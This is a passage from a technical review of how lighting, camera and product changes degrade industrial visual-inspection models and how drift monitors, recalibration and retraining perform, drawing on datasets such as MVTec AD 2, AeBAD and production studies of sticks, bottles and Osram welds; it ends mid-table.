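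One of those 29 windows had a value about 20 times the average, apparently because of ordinary daytime traffic, and it largely determined the threshold. If the researchers had happened to leave it out, the threshold would have been lower and normal busy periods might have set off alarms. A plant should therefore sample its normal variation over several material batches and seasons if it can. It should also keep the reference set fixed between deliberate updates, because a monitor that compares each day only with the day before may never detect a lamp that loses 1% of its output every week.

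### Trivial changes in large samples

With enough images, a test can detect differences too small to matter. To be significant at the 5% level, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic has to exceed 0.19 for two sets of 100 images, but only 0.006 for two sets of 100,000. If average brightness normally varies between images with a standard deviation of five grey levels, the test could detect a difference of less than a tenth of a grey level between the larger sets.

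*Failing Loudly* found a statistically detectable difference between the supplied training and test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which researchers generally treat as equivalent. The difference was mostly in the sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training images. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 3 in 10 billion, but the difference did not noticeably reduce the classifier's accuracy.

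A small p-value means only that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone, not that it harms accuracy. An engineer can avoid many alarms about harmless changes by requiring a minimum size of change as well as statistical significance. For brightness, the minimum could be the largest difference seen between two good weeks, or the smallest dimming that changes the model's decisions on stored parts.

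## Industrial parts photographed under changed conditions

The tests in the last section can show that images have changed, but not how much accuracy the change has cost. To measure the cost, researchers photograph industrial parts under one set of conditions and train an anomaly detector on the good ones. They then test it on labelled parts of the same kind in different light, from another angle or against another background. These datasets are much closer to a production line than the animals, tissue slides and aerial images in most of the earlier experiments. Some detectors lose almost nothing under changed conditions, while others can no longer tell good parts from defective ones. (AUROC appears below as a percentage, so 50% is no better than chance.)

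### Four datasets

*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) introduced AeBAD, a dataset of aircraft engine blades. Part of it shows single blades, and the rest is videos of blades mounted on a rotating disc. The test images of good blades differ from the training images of good blades mainly in lighting and camera view, and some test images also have a different background.

In *Robust AD*, Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) argue that earlier robustness benchmarks altered images with software, which often fails to capture the complexity of real changes. Their dataset, RobustAD, contains real images taken under controlled changes in conditions. They also propose reporting the relative loss, by which a fall from 90% to 72% is a loss of 20%.

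*Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) presents M2AD, a dataset that shows each object from several viewpoints under ten lighting conditions. Varying both suits inspection because a lamp may cause glare from one angle but not from another.

MVTec AD 2, by Heckler-Kram and colleagues, is the most useful of the four for this topic. It contains more than 8,000 images of cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. According to *SuperAD* (2025), each object appears under at least four lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and additional lamps. The machine-vision company MVTec keeps some of the test labels secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test set.

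Two of the secret test sets show the same scenes, with identical parts and defects. According to *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026), one uses the lighting from the training images and the other uses a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting. Any difference between a detector's results on the two sets must therefore come from the lighting.

### Why changed light raises anomaly scores

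PatchCore compares images patch by patch. Its anomaly score is the largest distance between any patch of the new image and the nearest stored patch of a good part. In the notation of Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, this is

score = max over patches p of [ min over stored patches m of ‖z_p − m‖ ],

where z_p is the embedding of patch p. Nothing in the formula depends on why a patch is unusual, so a shadow can raise the score just as a scratch does. Liao and colleagues report that a change of conditions tends to raise scores overall, but by different amounts for different patches.

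Suppose each image has only two patches, a flat area and an edge, and the station rejects any part that scores above 1.5. The scratch is on the flat area:

| | Distance, flat area | Distance, edge | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good part, usual light | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Pass |
| Scratched part, usual light | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | Reject |
| Good part, dim light | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Reject |
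| Scratched part, dim light | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Reject |

In dim light, the edge looks unfamiliar on every part, and the scratch has less contrast. The station now rejects good parts, and it still rejects the scratched part, but because of the edge rather than the scratch. If an engineer raises the threshold to 1.9 to stop the false rejects, the scratched part passes too. No threshold can separate the good part from the scratched one, because they have the same score.

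Other types of detector have the same problem. RD4AD trains one network to reproduce the internal features of another on good parts, and treats any mismatch as a sign of a defect. When Liao and colleagues changed the brightness or contrast of their test images, RD4AD tended to mark the whole object or the whole background as defective.

### Synthetic and real changes

Baitieva and colleagues compared changes made by software with changes made when the photos were taken. For the synthetic test, they used 12 products from three datasets and applied one or two random alterations to each test image. These included blur, noise, shadows, changes in brightness or contrast, and small rotations. For the real test, they used AeBAD, where the photographers had changed the background, lighting or camera angle.

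The table gives the AUROC before and after each kind of change. The percentages in brackets show how much of its above-chance AUROC each detector lost. For example, PatchCore lost (91.6 − 74.4) / (91.6 − 50) = 41% under synthetic changes.

| Detector | Synthetic changes | Real changes (AeBAD) |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 → 74.4 (41%) | 71.9 → 70.3 (7%) |
| RD4AD | 90.7 → 48.6 (all) | 80.7 → 77.0 (12%) |
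| MMR | 91.2 → 65.2 (63%) | 84.8 → 81.8 (9%) |
| CSFlow | 87.9 → 59.4 (75%) | 63.7 → 56.3 (54%) |
| MSFlow | 87.9 → 53.6 (91%) | 62.2 → 50.7 (94%) |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 → 56.5 (79%) | 60.4 → 52.1 (80%) |
| DRAEM | 77.6 → 52.4 (91%) | 59.6 → 54.8 (50%) |
| GLASS | 86.3 → 55.9 (84%) | 72.7 → 55.6 (75%) |

For the first three detectors, the real changes were far less harmful than the synthetic ones. But GLASS, which learns from artificially generated defects, did badly in both tests, and so did MSFlow and SimpleNet. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that real changes are mild. The two tests also favour different detectors. PatchCore was the best under synthetic changes, while MMR and RD4AD were better under real ones. (MMR comes from the paper that introduced AeBAD, so its good result there is less surprising.)

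Baitieva and colleagues suggest that PatchCore performed well under synthetic changes because it leaves out the first layer of its network, while RD4AD and MSFlow may rely too much on that layer. They note elsewhere that this choice of layers makes PatchCore less effective at finding small defects.

With missed defects limited to 2%, even PatchCore could pass only 14.2% of good parts after the synthetic changes, down from 40.9% before them. RD4AD fell from 44.7% to 2.0%. These figures are optimistic for a production line, because the calculation uses labels for the changed images to set the threshold, while a plant would still be using its old threshold.

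### Why the two tests disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers calculated AUROC. On AeBAD, they averaged the results for the three kinds of change. In the synthetic test, they calculated a single AUROC across images altered in different ways, so a good part with a heavy shadow was ranked against a defective part with a slight rotation. As the first section showed, combining conditions lowers AUROC if scores shift from one condition to another, even when the ranking within each condition stays the same.

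This cannot be the whole explanation. Liao and colleagues applied one alteration at a time to the whole test set, at the highest severity, and PatchCore still lost a great deal:

| Images | Unchanged | Noise | Blur | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (an older dataset) | 98.8% | 80.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 60.9% |
| Real-IAD | 90.4% | 60.3% | 76.8% | 62.6% | 49.7% |

The performance loss also depends on the product. Under the same brightness change, PatchCore lost seven points on one dataset and 28 on the other. In Baitieva and colleagues' synthetic test, it lost eight points on BTAD, which includes a product with unusually large defects, and 25 points on Real-IAD, where many defects are small. A plant inspecting for hairline cracks should probably expect results closer to those for Real-IAD. The real test used only engine blades, so it did not measure the effect on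 other products.

The changes may also have differed in strength. The synthetic ones could halve an image's brightness or raise it by half, and many images received two changes at once. Nobody has measured the AeBAD changes on the same scale. Synthetic changes can also be milder than real ones, not just harsher. For example, multiplying every pixel by 0.6 darkens an image evenly, whereas a failing lamp may darken only one side.

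The safest test for a plant is to photograph its own good and defective parts with the lamps dimmed or the camera slightly moved. Software can simulate many such changes with little effort, but these results give little reason to trust its estimate of how much each change would hurt the model's performance.

### Lost ranking and moved scores

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured separately how much a detector's ranking deteriorates and how much its scores move. They used MVTec LOCO, a dataset of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Software darkened the test images by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank them by 5%, 10% or 15%. The researchers calculated AUROC for each of these six changes separately and averaged the results. They then mixed all six with unchanged images and calculated it again:

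| Detector | Unchanged images | Each change separately | All conditions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |

The drop from the first column to the second comes from poorer ranking of images. In darkened images, for instance, CSAD was worse at telling complete products from incomplete ones. The drop from the second column to the third comes mainly from scores that shift between conditions, which was the larger problem for SALAD.

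If the lighting change has only shifted the scores, a plant can measure the light and use a separate threshold for each lighting condition. If the scores no longer separate defective parts from good ones, new thresholds cannot fix that, and the plant has to restore the original lighting or change the detector.

A fixed threshold would have failed badly with either CSAD or SALAD. At the strongest settings, both gave most good products a higher score than the median defective product received in unchanged images. A plant that set its threshold at that median would have missed half of the defective products in ordinary light and still rejected most good products after the change.

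Efe and Temizel trained the classifier in the last row on good images and on copies that an AI image editor had altered to contain faults, such as a second pushpin in a compartment meant for one. Its score is the total probability it gives to the faulty classes, so it doesn't compare a new image with stored good ones. This version was trained without darkened or shrunken images. A plausible explanation for its stability is that dim light affects the evidence for "good" and for "faulty" in similar ways, whereas a distance from good images may grow with any change. Efe and Temizel tested only two kinds of synthetic change and make no claim about real ones. They also left out scratches and similar surface damage, which dim light can hide more easily than it can hide a missing part.

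### Regular and mixed lighting in MVTec AD 2

The two secret test sets of MVTec AD 2 provide the clearest evidence about real changes of light. Researchers usually report the pixel F1 score, which compares the pixels a detector marks as defective with those that really are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of marked pixels that are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that the detector marks. Unlike AUROC, F1 requires a fixed threshold. Roming and colleagues set the threshold without using any defective parts. They hold back an eighth of the good training images, find the 95th percentile of the pixel scores in those images, and multiply it by about 1.3 to 1.5. They use the same threshold in both kinds of lighting, as a plant would.

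| Detector | Pixel F1, regular lighting | Pixel F1, mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| RoBiS | 51.0% | 46.5% | 9% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |

SuperADD, Roming and colleagues' detector, works like PatchCore but uses a much larger pretrained network. It also randomly brightens or darkens its training images by up to 20%, which may explain some of its stability. ISVL, RoBiS and SuperAD come from a 2025 competition on the same dataset. These newer detectors lost little of their score in mixed lighting, while EfficientAD, an older, faster detector, lost almost half.

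PatchCore's small loss is misleading because its score was already very low. AU-PRO is a more informative measure. It is the share of each defect that a detector marks, averaged over thresholds that falsely mark at most 5% of the good pixels. With larger input images, PatchCore's AU-PRO fell from 41.9% to 35.8% and EfficientAD's from 40.0% to 25.3%. *SuperAD* reports a fall of 51.1% for MSFlow, which also did badly under real changes on AeBAD.

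SuperADD's losses, which averaged three points, also differed widely between products. Its F1 for cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%, and for wall plugs from 26.4% to 18.4%. These two products, already the most difficult in regular lighting, account for nearly four-fifths of the total loss. The score for rice rose slightly, and those for sheet metal, fruit jelly and vials fell by less than one point.

### Difficult parts and difficult light

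SuperADD's F1 was 43 points short of perfect even in regular lighting and fell only three more points when the light changed, so most of its errors have nothing to do with changed lighting. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, warn that comparisons between datasets mix the effect of changed conditions with the difficulty of the dataset. They cite an AUROC for PatchCore of 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD. That 28-point gap exists mainly because AeBAD's blades are harder to inspect, since PatchCore reached only 71.9% on AeBAD in Baitieva and colleagues' test before anything had changed.

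INP-Former summarises the normal content of each image in a few "prototypes" and looks for areas that it cannot reconstruct from them. *Reproducing INP-Former* reports that, with six prototypes, the model's AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2. On the MVTec AD 2 images taken in regular lighting, it was 68.2%, so about 31 of the 36 points were lost without any change in lighting.

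The paper also compares each lighting condition with regular lighting. The table gives the change in AUROC for versions with one prototype and with six. The conditions called "shift" are further lighting changes, which differ from product to product:

| Lighting | Products | One prototype | Six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | 8 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Underexposed | 8 | −2.6 | −4.0 |
| Shift 1 | 8 | −5.1 | −1.7 |
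| Shift 2 | 7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shift 3 | 7 | −6.7 | −2.5 |
| Shift 4 | 1 (vials) | +6.7 | +12.0 |

Underexposure seems to be more harmful than overexposure, possibly because a dark image contains less detail, but the samples are tiny. With five good images and 15 defective ones, for example, there are only 75 pairs of a good and a defective part to compare. Each good image belongs to 15 of those pairs, so one unusual image can move the AUROC by 20 points. The results for cans are erratic, with underexposure lowering the AUROC by nine points for the version with one prototype and raising it by ten for the version with six.

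The 12-point gain in AUROC for vials is especially suspect because AU-PRO fell by 13 points on the same images. The detector had become better at picking out defective vials but worse at locating the defects. Unless this is chance, it may have been reacting to something other than the defects. An engineer who looked only at AUROC would think the new light had helped.

### Recalibration with a few good parts

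When a plant's operators know that conditions have changed, they can recalibrate the detector instead of retraining it. Han and colleagues do this with images of at most eight good parts, taken under the new conditions and checked by a person. At each position in the image, their method finds how these images differ. It treats the differences as irrelevant and removes them from every new image and from the stored images of good parts.

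With eight images, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD. On two datasets without deliberate changes, the method made little difference on average. The large gain on MVTec AD 2 is probably overstated because the researchers took the eight images from the test set, which shows the same scenes in several kinds of light. Some of the objects used for testing may therefore have also appeared in those eight images. When the researchers excluded those scenes, the gains were smaller but still positive for most detectors.

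The method can also remove evidence of a defect. If the eight good parts have harmless scratches in different places, it may discount any scratch in those places and miss a serious one. It also requires each part to appear in the same position in every image.

Liao and colleagues adapt the detector using unlabelled images taken under the new conditions, including some that show defects. This raised PatchCore's AUROC under changed contrast from 60.9% to 84.5% on MVTec AD. The plant does not have to check the parts in these images, but the adapted detector has a new, untested miss rate.

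### Anomaly detectors as drift detectors

Baitieva and colleagues remark that most anomaly detectors could detect drift. They did not test this, but the idea is reasonable because the sensitivity that causes false rejects could also reveal drift. The station already calculates a score for every part, so a monitor would need almost no extra computation.

The median score is a good choice for such a monitor because a dim lamp affects every part, while defects affect too few parts to move the median much. In the example with two patches, the dim lamp raises a good part's score from 1.1 to 1.8. If the share of defective parts rises from 1% to 5% and all of them score high, the overall median only moves from about the 50.5th to the 52.6th percentile of good parts' scores. The reject rate would rise in both cases, so tracking it alongside the median can help to distinguish a lamp fault from a bad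 batch.

The positions of the high scores are also useful. Scratches usually appear in different places, so averaging the anomaly maps of several hundred parts largely removes them. A new reflection stays in the same place and would stand out in the average. So would marks from a damaged tool that hits every part in the same spot, so somebody still has to look at the parts.

A rise in the median score doesn't show how much damage the change has done. A harmless new surface finish could raise every score, in which case the plant might only need a new threshold. But the detector might also no longer reliably rank defective parts above good ones, as happened with CSAD. The median can also stay the same while the detector gets worse, for example if a slightly blurred lens softens fine scratches without making good parts look unusual.

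Robustness to lighting changes can also make drift harder to notice. A detector like SuperADD, which tolerates moderate changes in brightness, may not reveal that a lamp is fading until the light falls outside the range it can handle, so a plant using one needs a separate check on the lamp. Letting software raise the threshold automatically whenever the median rises would also be risky. This would stop the false rejects and the alarm, but in the two-patch example it would also cause the scratched part to be accepted.

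### New products in a gearbox dataset

The parts may change while the camera and lights stay the same. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (Bauer, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studies this with used gearboxes. Remanufacturers take worn products apart and decide which components are good enough to reuse, so they constantly meet unfamiliar parts and kinds of wear.

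The researchers dismantled a BMW gearbox and a Mini gearbox, photographed 46 components tooth by tooth and cut the photographs into 15,588 small images. They labelled each image as acceptable or defective and trained several classifiers. The classifiers faced four tests, in which the test images were increasingly different from the training images:

1. The researchers divided the images at random, so neighbouring teeth of the same gear could appear in both training and testing.
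2. They separated the images by camera set-up, so that a classifier might train on one side of a gear's teeth and face the other side in the test.
3. They tested the classifiers on components that were absent from training.
4. They tested them on an entire category that was absent from training, such as synchroniser rings.

In the random test, every fully trained classifier had an average F1 above 96%. Averages were lower in the other tests, and ranged from 63% to 71% on new categories. If F1 measures the defective class, a classifier that called every image defective would score about 63% on the whole dataset, so the trained classifiers may have been of little use on new categories. A plant that validates its model on randomly chosen images, as many do, could wrongly expect a similar score to the 96% on next year's product.

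For most components in the dataset, either almost all the images show acceptable parts or almost all show defective ones. A classifier can therefore do well in the random test by recognising the component instead of the damage, but this shortcut fails on new components. Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage it by training networks to give all defective images similar embeddings, whichever component they show. For one network, this raised the average F1 on new categories from about 71% to 76%. Nearly all the gain came from a single category, and results for synchroniser rings and collars became slightly worse.

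Some errors occurred because what counts as damage depends on the component. On one worn cast component, the classifier treated an uneven surface as damage, although the researchers considered it acceptable there. They call this concept drift. Adjusting the lights or the threshold would not fix it, because the classifier needs to learn what is acceptable on that component.

The study also contains limited evidence about confidence scores. While checking their labels, the researchers reviewed 635 images where a classifier's confidence was below 75%, and changed the labels of 106. Low confidence was thus a good way to find borderline cases among familiar components. On unfamiliar components, the classifier made some errors with high confidence, but the researchers leave a proper test of confidence and calibration to future work.

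### Damage measured without a monitor

Studies of changed conditions seldom test whether a monitor would have detected the resulting drop in model performance. Baitieva and colleagues make a suggestion about drift but did not test it, which they could have done by tracking the scores of their altered images and counting the alarms. Without such a test, nobody knows whether an alarm would have come before the first missed defect or only after many had been missed.

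The main measures don't show how many good parts a station would start to reject, because AUROC and AU-PRO leave out the operating threshold and pixel F1 counts pixels instead of parts. The test sets also contain a far larger share of defective parts than a normal line produces, and their lighting changes all at once. A monitor that detects such a change immediately might take weeks to detect a lamp that fades by 1% a week.

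Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by starting with images in regular light, gradually mixing in images from another condition, and recording both the alarms and the detector's errors. They might find that overexposure triggers an alarm without making the detector less accurate, while underexposure causes missed defects before the alarm. The public images of MVTec AD 2 have the necessary labels, but they include at most 12 good ones per product and condition, and the smallest window in the last section needs 16. Someone would have to photograph several hundred good parts under each light, which would be tedious but inexpensive because factories have plenty of good parts.

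## Studies of models on working production lines

On a working line, conditions change without warning, and several changes can happen at once, unlike in the last section's experiments, where researchers changed the lighting on purpose. Few published studies have measured how such changes affect an inspection model, and some that use images of real parts simulate the drift with software. Abbassi and colleagues give the most detailed account of real failures, on one line that prints wooden ice-lolly sticks and another that packs glass bottles.

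### Two models that failed in production

The stick model checks the printed logo and text. The bottle model checks bottles in boxes of six, photographed from above, for broken necks, cracked bottoms and bottles packed the wrong way up. Both are classifiers that sort images into good and defective. The engineers wanted an F1 score of 95%, here calculated on whole images rather than pixels, and allowed a model onto the line for testing once it reached 90% at validation. Both models met that requirement and then did much worse on site:

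| | Printed sticks | Glass bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1,212 | 1,195 |
| Production images | 356 | 455 |
| F1 at validation | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| F1 in production | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy in production | 76% | 67% |

The stick model has the lower F1 but the higher accuracy because F1 ignores the images that a model correctly assigns to the other class. If the F1 is for a single class, the stick model correctly identified only about 35 images of that class, correctly assigned 237 to the other class, and made 84 errors.

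Abbassi and colleagues collected the production images during periods when the models were failing. The figures therefore show how poorly the models can perform during such periods, but not how often these periods occur or how quickly accuracy falls.

Two experts examined a sample of the images to find the causes. On the stick line, a damaged ink dispenser was smudging the prints. The defects in the training images were pale prints, off-centre text, and logos with missing parts, so the model had learned to detect missing or misplaced ink but not extra ink. Most of the smudged sticks that it classified correctly also had a fault of a type found in the training images, such as an off-centre print.

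On the bottle line, the camera's exposure settings did not suit the ambient light, and at the same time a new defect had appeared, an open mark in the body of the bottle. The model's predictions for bottles with this mark were almost random. A light meter might have detected the lighting problem, but not the new mark or the smudged ink.

### Errors caught by the confidence filter

Abbassi and colleagues wanted to retrain each model on production images without labeling them by hand. They used the model's own predictions as labels and tried to filter out the wrong ones. Their first filter removes predictions with low confidence, after temperature scaling to correct overconfidence. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which the model's F1 on the remaining validation images reached 95%. The threshold was 0.79 for the sticks and 0.58 for the bottles. With two classes, confidence is never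 below 0.5, so the bottle filter removes only predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.58.

The paper gives the shares of correct and wrong predictions that the filter accepted and rejected, from which the following figures can be calculated:

| | Predictions that were wrong | Predictions with low confidence | Errors caught | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks, validation | 5.4% | 9.2% | 39% | 3.6% |
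| Sticks, production | 23.7% | 17.7% | 30% | 20.2% |
| Bottles, validation | 6.4% | 4.3% | 41% | 4.0% |
| Bottles, production | 32.7% | 4.0% | 7% | 31.8% |

On the bottle line, errors became five times as common while the share of low-confidence predictions fell slightly, so an engineer tracking that share would have seen nothing wrong. On the stick line, the share nearly doubled, which could have been a warning. Average confidence might have been more informative than the share of predictions below a threshold, but the paper doesn't report it.

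The validation sets had only about 240 images each, with roughly 13 errors for the sticks and 15 for the bottles. The drop from 39% to 30% could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 41% to 7% is too large to explain that way.

*Handling data drift in deep learning-based quality monitoring* (2025) evaluated calibration methods on images of friction stir welds and found that well-calibrated models were better at predicting their own failures. This result is more favorable to using confidence than that of Abbassi and colleagues, but the two are compatible. Abbassi and colleagues also calibrated their models, but on images from before the change, and calibration can improve a model's ability to predict its failures without making it good enough.

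### Errors caught by the embedding filter

The second filter removes images that look unlike the original ones. It represents each image as 64 numbers from a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, plus a histogram of pixel values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual the image is. This method repeatedly splits the data at random, and an image that is isolated after only a few splits counts as an outlier.

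The engineers had no examples of real drift when they tuned the filter, so they blurred, sharpened and brightened the original images, but did not darken any. They wanted the filter to accept images up to 1.8 times as bright as the originals and reject those at least 2.5 times as bright.

When applied alone to the production images, the filter gave these results:

| | Sticks | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
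| Correct predictions rejected, as a share of all images | 18.6% | 34.1% |
| Wrong predictions rejected, as a share of all images | 10.3% | 25.1% |
| Share of correct predictions rejected | 24% | 51% |
| Share of wrong predictions rejected | 43% | 77% |

On both lines, most of the images the filter rejected as unusual were ones the model had classified correctly, so a rejection is weak evidence of an error. The filter was still better than rejecting images at random, because it rejected a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the correct ones.

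The choice of embedding strongly affected the results. When the bottle filter used only the histogram, 56% of the images it kept had wrong labels, compared with 33% before filtering. A likely reason is that ambient light changed the histograms of many bottles that the model still classified correctly, while a mark on a bottle hardly changes the histogram.

It is also unclear whether the filter would have worked as an alarm. It rejected 29% of the stick images and 59% of the bottle images, but Abbassi and colleagues report rejection rates only for the failing periods. They tried settings at which the isolation forest treats from 1% to more than a third of its own training images as outliers, so a 29% rejection rate might be normal even when nothing is wrong. They also don't report when the filter would first have shown a change, or how many defects would have passed by then.

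### Wrong labels that remained

Abbassi and colleagues summarise the result of using both filters as less than 9% of erroneous labels retained. This figure is easy to misread, because it is the number of wrong labels kept divided by the number of all production images, including those the filters threw away:

| | Sticks | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Images kept | 59.2% | 36.9% |
| Wrong labels kept, as a share of all images | 8.9% | 5.5% |
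| Wrong labels as a share of the images kept | 15% | 15% |
| Share of all wrong labels that survived | 37% | 17% |

The third row matters most for retraining, and the paper gives its figures in the text. About 32 of the 211 stick images and about 25 of the 168 bottle images used for retraining had the wrong label.

### Retraining on a model's own labels

If a model labels a smudged stick as good, retraining on that label reinforces the mistake. Self-labelling can't teach the model to recognise a new kind of defect. It can help the model adapt to new conditions if the model still classifies the images correctly, as with good bottles in brighter light.

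Abbassi and colleagues retrained each model on 80% of the production images and used the other 20%, mixed with original validation images, to check progress. That 20% also carried the model's own labels, so a consistent mistake would not show up in the check. They then measured F1 with the true labels:

| | Sticks: original / production images | Bottles: original / production images |
|---|---|---|
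| Before retraining | 93.2% / 45.8% | 93.3% / 76.6% |
| Retrained on all production images | 91.7% / 48.8% | 80.2% / 71.4% |
| Retrained on filtered images | 88.0% / 59.7% | 93.8% / 79.1% |

Without filters, retraining made the bottle model worse on both sets of images, probably because a third of the labels were wrong. With filters, the stick model improved by 14 points on the production images and the bottle model by 2.5. These gains are probably overstated, because the production images used for scoring included those used for retraining. Neither model came near the 90% the engineers required before site testing.

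The researchers still recommend alerting the maintenance team to the fault and deploying the retrained stick model, because they think future images will probably resemble recent ones. But once somebody repairs the ink dispenser, the prints should return to normal, and on normal prints the retrained model is five points worse than the old one. Repairing the dispenser and keeping the old model seems better, although the plant would still need to add smudged prints to its training data in case the fault returns.

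They plan to retrain at regular intervals, during production pauses. Some plants could not do this. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), correcting a model in regulated manufacturing can take weeks to months, because the quality engineers who see the errors must pass them to specialists, who retrain and revalidate the model. The paper proposes letting quality engineers correct an anomaly detector's stored data directly, without retraining.

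### Weld inspection at Osram

Mascha (2026), in *Operating Visual Machine Learning Systems in a Manufacturing Environment*, describes real changes on an Osram line in Germany that makes headlight lamps. A camera photographs a laser weld through a pinhole in the lamp's socket. The first neural network learned from 5,000 images taken over three days and reached nearly 100% accuracy at validation. When Mascha ran it alongside the old inspection software, its performance soon fell and it missed critical defects. There were several causes:

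- After a month, welds with two beads of metal appeared. The training images had included only single beads.
- Mechanical influences moved the weld to a different position in the image.
- Some images were blurred or overexposed, and the network tended to pass them.
- The unstable light source produced more variation over several weeks than the original images contained.
- The plant changed its view of which welds were acceptable, so people had to relabel some defective parts as good and some good parts as defective.

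One line thus had a new defect, covariate shift and concept shift during a single project. The thesis doesn't give error rates for this period, so it shows the variety of changes better than their effect on accuracy. After the weld moved, operators saw similar images receive different scores, and they trusted the network less even though further training fixed the problem.

Mascha's response, described in *VMLC* (2023), was to add a control chart, which factories already use to decide when a machine needs attention. A second network reconstructs each image, much like the vial model in the first section, and the chart tracks the average reconstruction error over each batch. If the average rises more than three standard deviations above its normal level, someone checks the camera or the process.

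Averaging makes the chart sensitive to small changes that affect every image. If the reconstruction error of single images has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 50 independent images has a standard deviation of 1/√50 = 0.14. The alarm level for averages is then only 0.42 above normal, a difference that would be unremarkable in a single image. Single images have a separate, higher limit, and any image above it goes to a person for labelling.

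#### Tests with simulated drift and a second camera

The drift in the main test was artificial. Software gradually shifted and rotated real weld images, and each "repair" returned them to their proper position. About 7,350 images passed through in batches of 50:

| When repairs took place | Repairs | False reject rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 23.6% | 46.3% |
| At fixed intervals | 4 | 5.5% | 24.7% |
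| At fixed intervals | 14 | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| After an alarm based on confidence | 14 | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| After an alarm based on reconstruction error | 4 | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| After every batch | 147 | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| No drift | – | 0.1% | 5.6% |

The comparison with fixed intervals is especially useful because many plants already service their cameras on a schedule. The chart and the schedule each led to four repairs, but the chart's miss rate was less than a third of the schedule's. The confidence alarm was as accurate as the chart but led to 14 repairs. Mascha tested each alarm at only one setting, so the higher number may partly reflect a threshold that was too sensitive.

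Real repairs are also less reliable than these. In the thesis, Mascha used software to search for the correct camera settings by trying to lower the reconstruction error. On the weld images, just over a third of the attempts restored the classifier to at least 95% of its original accuracy.

Another test used 7,500 real images from a second camera with different lighting and positioning. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over good and defective parts, was 79.6% on a mixture of images from both cameras. Mascha then chose 500 images, had them labelled correctly and retrained the classifier:

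| How the 500 images were chosen | Share from the second camera | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51% | 89.6% |
| Low confidence | 81% | 91.8% |
| High reconstruction error | 97% | 92.6% |

Choosing images by reconstruction error produced the largest gain, but random selection produced about three-quarters as much, so having 500 correct labels mattered more than how the images were chosen.

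#### Results from live use

The 2023 paper reports that the system had been in use on the real line for more than a year. According to Mascha, misclassifications fell by "multiple orders of magnitude" over several rounds of labelling and retraining. Osram planned to introduce the system on similar lines. The new labels explain at least part of the improvement, but the alarm's contribution is harder to judge. Mascha reports that the alarm has triggered no unnecessary interventions, but the same would be true of a broken alarm that never went off. A count of the real changes it detected or missed would be more informative.

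### Simulated drift on images of real parts

Banf and Steinhagen (2022), in *Supervising The Supervisor*, tested a monitor for new kinds of defect on two public datasets of steel-surface images. They simulated drift as described in the first section, by leaving some kinds of surface out of training and treating them as new defects. They used another kind to represent good steel, because the datasets have no images of it.

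The monitor applies an isolation forest to the classifier's embeddings. It flags a part that the classifier has passed if the part's outlier score is more than 3.5 median absolute deviations from the median score of the good training images. On one collection the monitor flagged an average of 95% of the new defects that the classifier had passed, and on the other 82%. The worst result was 49%, in an experiment where the classifier passed 65% of the new defects, so about a third of the new defects escaped both.

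No false alarm rate is given with these detection rates, and there are signs that it could be high. In all five experiments on the first collection, the scores of the good training images differed clearly from those of ordinary good test images (Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, p < 0.00002). The monitor used the classifier's training images as its reference data, a practice that Cobb and Van Looveren advise against for this reason.

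Even with a suitable reference set, the limit would produce regular false alarms. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 0.9% of good parts would exceed it, or about 11 an hour on a line that makes 1,250 parts an hour. A new defect on one part in 1,000 would add about one more flag an hour. An inspector could check 12 parts an hour, but a single flag would be weak evidence of a new defect.

Barberena, Saiz and Barandiaran (2025), in *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection Through MMD-Based Domain Adaptation*, also simulated drift in images of metal components. They used software to change the brightness or add noise, dust particles or vibration blur. They explain that real examples of drift are hard to obtain because plants keep their data confidential and work hard to prevent variation.

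The researchers applied four statistical tests, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also used mAP50 to measure how well a model found and located defects. This score combines precision and recall, and counts a defect as found if the predicted box sufficiently overlaps the true one.

| Change | mAP50 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value | MMD p-value | mAP50 after adaptation |
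|---|---|---|---|---|
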